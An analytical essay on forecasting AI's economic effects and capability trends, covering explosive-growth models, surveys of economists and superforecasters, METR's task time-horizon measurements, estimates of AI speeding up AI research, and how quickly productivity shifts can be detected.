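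Growth accelerates when the exponent on capital is above 1, which requires α above 0.68. At today's α of 0.4, the exponent is 0.72 and growth from investment fades. At 0.8, the exponent is 1.12 and each doubling of capital multiplies output by 2.17. The Foundation, a think tank, objects that this assumes an economy can always offset declining research productivity by putting more resources into research.

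Korinek and colleagues use essentially the same estimate from Bloom and reach a very different result. In their extreme scenario, a much larger research budget raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Gains from research take decades to build up. In their model, better research also doesn't lead to more automation, so they call the figure a probable lower bound. The two results are compatible because the condition for accelerating growth doesn't determine when the acceleration would become visible.

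Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, a model that combines investment in AI with automation. In GATE, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI automates about 27 percent of tasks and growth reaches 15.4 percent, which looks like less of an outlier when compared with GATE's results. In both models, growth depends largely on how soon AI takes over about a third of all work.

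### Why capable AI might not bring fast growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth from harmless-looking numbers, and they think AI's capabilities are already exploding. They still regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

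Moll and Imas's first argument is about compounding. Growth of 4.7 percent a year makes a country twice as rich in 15 years, which most people would consider a large gain. Growth of 16.6 percent makes it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They suspect that people who predict double-digit growth haven't thought about what those levels would mean. It's useful to keep the compounding in mind, but it isn't evidence that such growth can't happen.

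They then list what would have to be true, all at once, for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated, so that messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that people want from other people don't hold the economy back.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
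- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition on spending is another way of describing the elasticity of substitution. In the substitution example, automated tasks fall from 50 percent of spending to 31 percent when the elasticity is 0.5. As these tasks become cheaper, further improvements in AI add less to total output.

Multiplying the chances of the five conditions makes double-digit growth look too unlikely, because the conditions aren't independent. If AI automates research, it probably also automates other work quickly. Treating the conditions as independent and giving each a 60 percent chance, for example, would put the chance of all five holding at only 8 percent. The conditions may also be stricter than necessary. In GATE, growth passes 20 percent when AI does less than a third of all tasks, well short of economy-wide automation.

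Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would lose if the extreme scenario came true, because growth in that scenario passes 15 percent before 2030. But the bet tests only part of their claim, since they could win it even if growth reached 12 percent, which they also consider extremely unlikely.

The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti formalized the bottleneck argument in a model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in their results, output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that under other assumptions, growth in the same model passes 20 percent and heads toward infinity. Jones also co-authored the extreme scenario, so the different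 results come from different assumptions.

Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on several decades of past automation. This is a sensible starting point, but it builds the pace of that automation into the model. If AI takes over tasks much faster, the model's forecasts will be slow to reflect the change, as productivity forecasts were in the 1990s.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's impact is limited by how fast people and organisations change. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't assume that such bottlenecks are permanent, and treat them as something to study and reform.

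Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is relevant to the explosive-growth models, which depend on AI automating research as a whole. The test covered particular systems at one moment, and they plan to repeat it as models improve.

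Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, described the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI improving itself. He adds that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. His forecast is therefore for the current regime and, unlike most economic forecasts, includes a condition for abandoning it.

In *The Great Inflection*, Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, Besiroglu defends forecasts of faster growth by arguing that accelerations are something of a historical norm. Growth today is much faster than before the Industrial Revolution, and farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. He also points out that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones.

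Catch-up growth is evidence against the claim that organisations can't change fast enough. Countries that caught up built factories, moved workers into new jobs and reformed institutions within a generation. But they were copying technology and ways of working that already existed elsewhere. Nobody has worked out how a hospital or a law firm should operate when AI does most of the work, and doing so takes time even when the technology is ready. Older accelerations in growth are weaker evidence because they took centuries or longer.

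Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They concluded that none decisively rules it out. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI becomes capable of broadly replacing human labour. The economists who expect slower growth are mostly forecasting the next 10 or 15 years, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different periods.

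In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster answered 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours on each other's arguments, and their views still did not converge. Asterisk magazine attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which make it reasonable for people to stay close to the beliefs they started with.

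### What economists forecast if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues tried to find out where forecasters disagree. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists included specialists in AI and technological change as well as Nobel Prize winners.

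Respondents first forecast the US economy given everything they believed, including their uncertainty about AI. The median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, so the respondents were only slightly more optimistic.

They then forecast the same variables under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents also read a reminder that regulation, social norms and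 practical difficulties could delay the use of such systems.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. If the rapid scenario came true, their median forecasts would change as shown below. The historical comparisons come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| | All things considered | Given rapid AI progress | Last time the US was there |
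|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1992–2001 |
| Labour force participation in 2050 (%) | 58 | 55 | 1960s or earlier |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 (%) | not reported in the summary | 80 | 1939 |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in 2025. Economists forecast a fall to 55 percent and attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. When Karger and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts, growth in the rapid scenario was around 4 percent.

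Experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Differences among economists and among technologists were also larger than differences between the two groups.

A rough calculation shows why the pace of AI progress has so little effect on these forecasts. If economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, expect 3.5 percent growth in that scenario, and forecast 2.5 percent growth overall, they must expect about 2.3 percent in the other scenarios. This treats medians as averages. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent would raise the overall forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who expected 15 percent growth in the rapid scenario, but agreed with the economists about everything else, including the 14 percent chance, would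 forecast 4.1 percent overall.

### Anchoring or sound economics

Because regime changes are rare, economists can reasonably keep their all-things-considered growth forecast close to the old trend. But that caution can't explain their answers for the survey's rapid scenario, where they had to assume that the change in AI had happened and still raised their growth forecast by only one percentage point.

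All three figures in the table are within the range the United States has seen over the past century, although the scenario describes something no country has experienced. We would expect this from anchoring, the habit of starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little. Some of the economists' written reasons also suggest anchoring. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, which is the kind of argument that fails when the economy changes regime.

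Other reasons are stronger. The economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and lower immigration will hold growth back. The forecast is also bolder than it looks, because participation falls and fewer people would be producing the extra output.

We can check how much AI use the forecasts imply. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that US GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in the all-things-considered forecast. In the model behind the substitution example, AI would produce that gain by doing an extra fifth to a quarter of all tasks at 80 percent lower cost. That seems very little twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most kinds of work. But if AI cut costs by only 30 percent, it would have to do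 an extra two-thirds of all tasks. Under the scenario, AI is certain only to cost no more than a person, so an economist who expects it to stay fairly expensive could defend the forecast.

Economists also reported wide uncertainty, with 80 percent intervals for growth in 2050, given rapid progress, that run from 1 to 7 percent. That range includes growth well above anything in the record, though double-digit growth would still be a surprise. If anchoring is the explanation, it isn't limited to economists, because the AI professionals' median forecast was also 2.5 percent.

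The best evidence of anchoring comes from a survey that did not ask about growth. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When they put each person's answers into the model, median growth in 2030 was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

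When asked directly for a growth rate, members of the public in Karger's survey forecast 2.5 percent, about half the growth implied by people's own expectations of AI. Part of the gap may reflect the five months or more between the surveys and the different people who took part, and the model has its own assumptions about investment and substitution. About 30 percent of the adults in the later survey also expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suited it.

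## Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do

The growth forecasts in the previous section all start from assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasters can base these assumptions on expert judgement or on past trends. Expert panels have mostly predicted too little progress. Trend extrapolation did better until progress sped up, and within a year the old trend was too low by a factor of about four.

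### Solar power as a precedent

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is well known for underestimating the growth of solar power. For more than a decade, the main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations staying near their latest level, but they rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to 75 in 2016 and well over 300 in 2023. The 2009 edition forecast about 244 gigawatts of total capacity by 2030, and the world passed that in 2016. Plotted together, the scenarios form another hedgehog chart, with flat forecast lines below the steeply rising line of actual installations.

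The IEA replies that its projections are scenarios based on stated policies, not predictions. This is a fair defence of any single edition, but a weaker one after ten years of errors in the same direction. Projecting flat installations applies the last-value rule, which always lags behind a growing series. If installations grow by 30 percent a year, the rule is 23 percent too low after one year and 73 percent too low after five. Assuming that the latest growth rate would continue would have worked much better.

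Forecasts also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the yearly decline between 2010 and 2020. They averaged 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

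Way and colleagues instead use an experience curve:

cost = constant × (total units ever produced)^(−b)

For solar, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20 percent (b is about 0.32). The forecasts start from the latest cost, and their margins of error widen for dates further ahead. They rely on tests in which researchers forecast the costs of more than 50 technologies from past dates and compared the forecasts with later costs. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

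One weakness of the tests is that long cost records exist mainly for technologies that people kept making. The method also works only if the rate of improvement stays roughly constant. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and that he later predicted technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams relied on the curve alone, whereas solar costs had a well-understood reason to keep falling, since cheaper panels sold more and selling more made them cheaper.

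### How expert forecasts of AI turned out

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent by June 2022, but by then a Google model had scored 50 percent, a level they had not expected until 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose participants also forecast explosive growth, asked about MATH and three other milestones. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best secondary-school students. In 2025 the institute reported what probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred:

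| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score by June 2025 | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score by June 2025 | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score by June 2025 | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. The same improvements in language models produced all four outcomes, so they amount to one large surprise rather than four independent tests. The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, who had the better forecasting record.

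A later panel from the institute misjudged existing AI capabilities as well as future ones. Most of its 46 biology and biosecurity experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test before 2030. In 2025 the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model might already have done so.

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted toward earlier dates, consistent with AI progress having been faster than expected. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that between surveys one year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. But differences in question wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year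 revision. Sarma and colleagues also note that few such forecasts have resolved, so there is little basis for judging whose probabilities to trust.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

A benchmark score stops at 100 percent, so it can't grow for long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure without a ceiling. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and take the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They then run an AI agent six times on every task and fit a curve:

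probability of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The time horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. Success varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with people who, like someone new to a project, lack the background knowledge that an employee has.

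In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model's horizon was about one hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowdown, and without one it couldn't estimate where the curve would level off.

### How wrong the old trend was

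The table extends the seven-month doubling trend, starting from one hour in March 2025, and compares it with the longest horizons METR had measured for models released by each date.

| Date | Seven-month trend (hours) | Measured (hours) | Measured ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.0 | about 1 | 1 |
| August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.3 (GPT-5) | 1.4 |
| November 2025 | 2.2 | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
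| February 2026 | 3.0 | about 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 |
| November 2026 | 7.2 | up to 27 | 3.7 |

The old trend, a doubling every seven months starting from one hour, gives about 7 hours after twenty months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend was too low each time, and its errors grew for a year, as forecast errors do after a trend break.

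The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of harder tasks. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from February 2026 and reached 27 hours in November, the February horizon would have been about 4 hours, not 12. Either the February figure was too high, or the new tasks produce lower estimates than the old ones would have. A forecaster who joins the two sets into one line would conclude that progress slowed sharply in 2026, with horizons doubling about every eight months, although METR estimates that progress sped up.

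### AI research as a cause of the break

AI may be improving faster because it now does part of the research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

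*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines benchmark scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

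The cause of the faster pace affects what should happen next. A better training method might raise the pace for a year or two before its gains run out. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the doubling time should keep shrinking, and forecasts that assume a constant 3.6 months will again be too low.

Speeding up one kind of work doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If half of all research sped up that much and the rest didn't, research as a whole would go only 1.3 times as fast. METR (2026) also judged it unlikely, though it was not certain,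 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Few outsiders predicted a speed-up of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outside forecasters lacked information that Anthropic had, so they could not meet one of the basic conditions for predicting a break. They still have only part of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

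### What makes the trend hard to read

Benchmarks stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. Suppose the odds of a correct answer grow about thirteenfold each year. A score of 7 percent would rise to 50 percent after one year, 93 percent after two, and about 99.4 percent after three. Progress is just as fast in the third year as in the first, but the score rises by only about 6 points instead of 43. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

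METR's measure was meant to avoid this, but it ran short of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. The suite METR used in early 2026 had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 percent interval for that model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

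It is also uncertain how much progress a given increase in time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This might explain part of the apparent speed-up before March 2025, when the best models were crossing that easier range, but it can't explain the speed-up since, because they had already passed it.

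ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the slope too, but this is untested.

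The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks need clear success criteria so that software can score the answers. Clear criteria also make a skill easier to train, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs a quick and reliable score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two open-ended tests in METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

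Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's everyday tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's for the same models. The gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

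Naam estimated the benchmark figures himself by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units, so part of the ratio may come from the conversion. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible as stated, which would keep an 80 percent horizon short however good the model was. Even if the conversion were off several-fold, the gap would still be large, and the internal figure matters more for forecasts of productivity.

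### Why progress could slow

The simplest argument for a slowdown is that no technology grows exponentially forever. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting runaway progress, thinks each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. He expects a new technology to take over each time, but it is harder to count on that happening by any particular date.

Growth in computing power has driven much of the progress so far. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive a model in which the two growth rates are proportional. In their model, if computing power grew half as fast, a time horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. The model excludes the possibility that AI could speed up its own research without more chips,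 but METR's evidence at Anthropic makes this possibility more likely.

AI developers' budgets limit how much computing power they can use. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, one training run would cost about $1.1 trillion in 2035. Spending growth has to slow well before then unless AI earns far more than it does now. A collapse in investment, which economists named as the most likely cause of the next recession, would make it slow sooner.

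Epoch AI also estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This is less of a concern now that models learn a great deal from reinforcement learning, which generates its own data. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, so a shortage of text could slow models' progress on open-ended work while the length of software tasks they can complete kept growing.

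### What a trend forecaster should have done

In March 2025 the data showed a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, but only about four months for the most recent models. Over twenty months, the first trend gives 7 hours and the second 32. With so few recent models, nobody could be sure which trend was right, so it was sensible to publish both figures. The outcome, up to 27 hours, falls between them.

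By August 2025 there was more evidence for the faster rate. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had earlier thought that an 8-hour horizon might arrive by then, so forecasts could also be too high. A forecaster who started from GPT-5's 2.3 hours but kept the historical 210-day doubling time would have predicted about 11 hours for November 2026. Using the 135-day doubling time instead gives about 25 hours. As with solar power, updating the level helped much less than updating the growth rate.

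In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster, and gave a range of 15 to 40. Two months later, after the 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

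Cotra's January forecast now looks better than her revision, though METR's new tasks may give lower readings and the year isn't quite over. The January forecast implied about 7 hours for February, which was inside the February reading's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the reading was weak evidence that the forecast had failed. Cotra also revised her forecast because agents had built a web browser and a C compiler. But she warned that the measurement was very noisy, and averaging the January forecast with the new reading would have been safer than replacing it.

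In November 2026 forecasters have a faster estimated doubling rate, a plausible cause for it and a new set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach about 270 hours in November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling time returns to seven months, they will reach about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The evidence favours the faster path for the next few months, because METR found no sign of a bottleneck, but forecasters should start a new series with the new tasks instead of joining it to the old one.

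## Which adjustments can be used for AI forecasts

AI capabilities have clearly left their old trend, but it is much less clear that productivity has. Forecasters of AI's economic effects can wait for the economic data to shift, or they can revise their forecasts now on other evidence. The choice depends partly on how long the data would take to shift.

### How long a shift takes to show

Robust devices, such as adding the latest error to the next forecast, respond only to a shift that is already in the data. Suppose that quarterly productivity growth, expressed at an annual rate, varies around its average with a standard deviation of s points, and the average then rises by d points. The average of n quarters has a standard error of s/√n. By the usual rule of thumb, a forecaster can tell the rise from noise once it is twice the standard error:

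d = 2s/√n, so n = (2s/d)²

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and its later editions give growth for the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. The standard deviation was about 1.6 points. But the sample is short and contains no recession, and growth has varied much more over the postwar period, so 3 points is safer for a forecast that covers many years.

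| Rise in average growth (points) | Time to detect it if s = 1.6 | Time to detect it if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 256 years | 900 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 1 year |

CBO's allowance for AI, 0.1 percentage points a year, is too small ever to be confirmed from aggregate productivity data. A robust device could detect growth like that in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario within about a year of its start. Detecting a rise of one percentage point in productivity growth, which would be worth about $3 trillion to the federal budget over ten years, could take most of a decade.

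The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old average exactly, that the shift is sudden, and that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. Most of these simplifications make the wait look shorter than it would be. The rule also detects a rise of exactly d only about half the time. Detecting it five times out of six takes 2.25 times as many quarters, or twenty years instead of nine.

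How unusual recent productivity growth looks depends on the baseline, the value of s and the start date. Growth averaged 2.8 percent over the 15 quarters, compared with 1.5 percent in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. That gap of 1.3 points is about three standard errors if s is 1.6, but only 1.7 standard errors if s is 3. Compared with the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, the gap is less than two standard errors for either value of s. Starting the sample in 2023 also makes growth look stronger, because productivity fell by 1.5 percent in 2022. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year.

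Revisions add to the difficulty, as they did in the 1990s. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, but by its November release the figure was 1.2 percent. For a model that predicted 1.5 percent, an intercept correction would have been positive after the first release and negative after the second. The bureau's 8 December release showed that its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 had risen from 3.6 to 4.9 percent in a month.

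Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025. He thought the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3 percent.

A regime-switching model can use the same data more efficiently, but it can't extract much more information from them. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated a 57 percent probability, based on labour productivity, that the US economy was in a high-growth regime at the end of 2025. Based on TFP, the probability was 21 percent. If labour productivity grew 1.5 percent a year in the low-growth regime and 3 percent in the high-growth one, those probabilities would imply forecasts of 2.4 and 1.8 percent. The SPF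 panel's ten-year forecast is also 1.8 percent.

When the economists ended the sample in 1997, the model gave rising but inconclusive probabilities, and labour productivity gave a more optimistic reading than TFP, as it does now. Today's reading is therefore what we would expect early in a boom, but we would also expect it from a temporary pickup, which their comparison did not include.

### Capability data shift sooner

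By the same arithmetic, forecasters of capabilities can detect a change in trend sooner. On METR's old trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months, or about 1.7 times a year. Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, so the gap between the two trends widens by about 1.6 doublings a year. If a typical measurement is off by half a doubling, the gap reaches twice that error after about seven months. For a measurement like that of Opus 4.6, which was off by perhaps 0.9 doublings, it takes about 14 months.

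In November 2025, eight months after METR published the seven-month doubling trend, the best measured horizon was 2.2 times the trend, close to the 2.1 expected from the arithmetic. A forecaster who re-estimates the level and the growth rate every few months can therefore keep up with capabilities, as long as the tests stay comparable.

Forecasters who keep up with AI capabilities can still get the economy wrong. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that they should set separate targets for what AI can do, what people use it for, how firms reorganise work, and how overall employment and wages change. Each step depends on other factors besides the previous step. For example, firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, so the gains of early adopters are a poor guide to those of later ones. With separate targets, forecasters can test and correct the early steps while the aggregate data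 are still too noisy to use.

### Which past episode

Historical-analogue methods can be used before new data arrive, but they need a past episode that resembles the present one. People usually compare AI with electrification, the IT boom of 1995 to 2004, or the Industrial Revolution.

Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Factories gained most when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and the IT boom began five years later. But firms can use AI on computers and networks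 they already have, so at least part of the delay should be shorter.

The IT boom is a closer comparison, but forecasters disagree about which year of it matches the present. If 2023 was like 1995, the boom has already begun, but if 2026 is like 1987, when computers were spreading through offices with little effect on productivity, the boom may still be eight years away. Luck, in the CSIS paper, rejects both versions. From 1987 to 1995, output grew by about 3 percent a year and hours worked were rising, whereas he says hours are falling today. He thinks the recovery after 2009 is a better match, because productivity rose then as firms cut jobs faster than output fell. Official figures only partly support his claim about hours, which were flat in 2024 and rose by 0.4 percent in 2025.

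The Industrial Revolution is the main precedent for a permanent rise in growth. British output per person probably grew by less than half a percent a year in the late eighteenth century and by about 1 percent a year from the 1830s. A forecaster who expects AI to raise growth by the same multiple would predict that today's rate will at least double, while one who expects growth to rise as slowly as it did then would predict little change for decades.

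The table turns these comparisons into forecasts of US output per hour. The assumed growth rate is 1.5 percent in ordinary years and 3 percent in a nine-year boom like that of 1995 to 2004.

| Analogy | Growth over the next ten years | Rise in output per hour by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification, from the 1880s | 1.5% | 16% |
| Recovery after 2009 | 1.5% | 16% |
| IT boom, if 2026 is like 1987 | 1.5% for eight years, then 3% | 20% |
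| IT boom, if 2023 was like 1995 | 3% until 2032, then 1.5% | 27% |
| Industrial Revolution, if growth triples | 4.5% | 55% |

All five forecasts are compatible with current productivity data, but the highest gain is more than three times the lowest, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which episode is chosen. The data since 2023 count somewhat against the electrification and 1987 comparisons, which predict no pickup yet. They can't separate the 1995 and 2009 comparisons, since productivity sped up in both cases. Those two now predict growth rates that differ by 1.5 points, and by the detection formula, it will take one to four years to tell them apart.

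None of these technologies could do research or write its own software. If AI affects growth mainly by automating research, there may be no historical precedent for it, and all the forecasts in the table will be irrelevant.

### Mixtures of regimes

Forecasters who can't choose between episodes can give each one a probability. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the economy will grow by 2 percent a year, a 15 percent chance of 3.5 percent and a 5 percent chance of 10 percent. The median forecast is 2 percent, the same as if AI did nothing. The mean is

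0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.6 percent.

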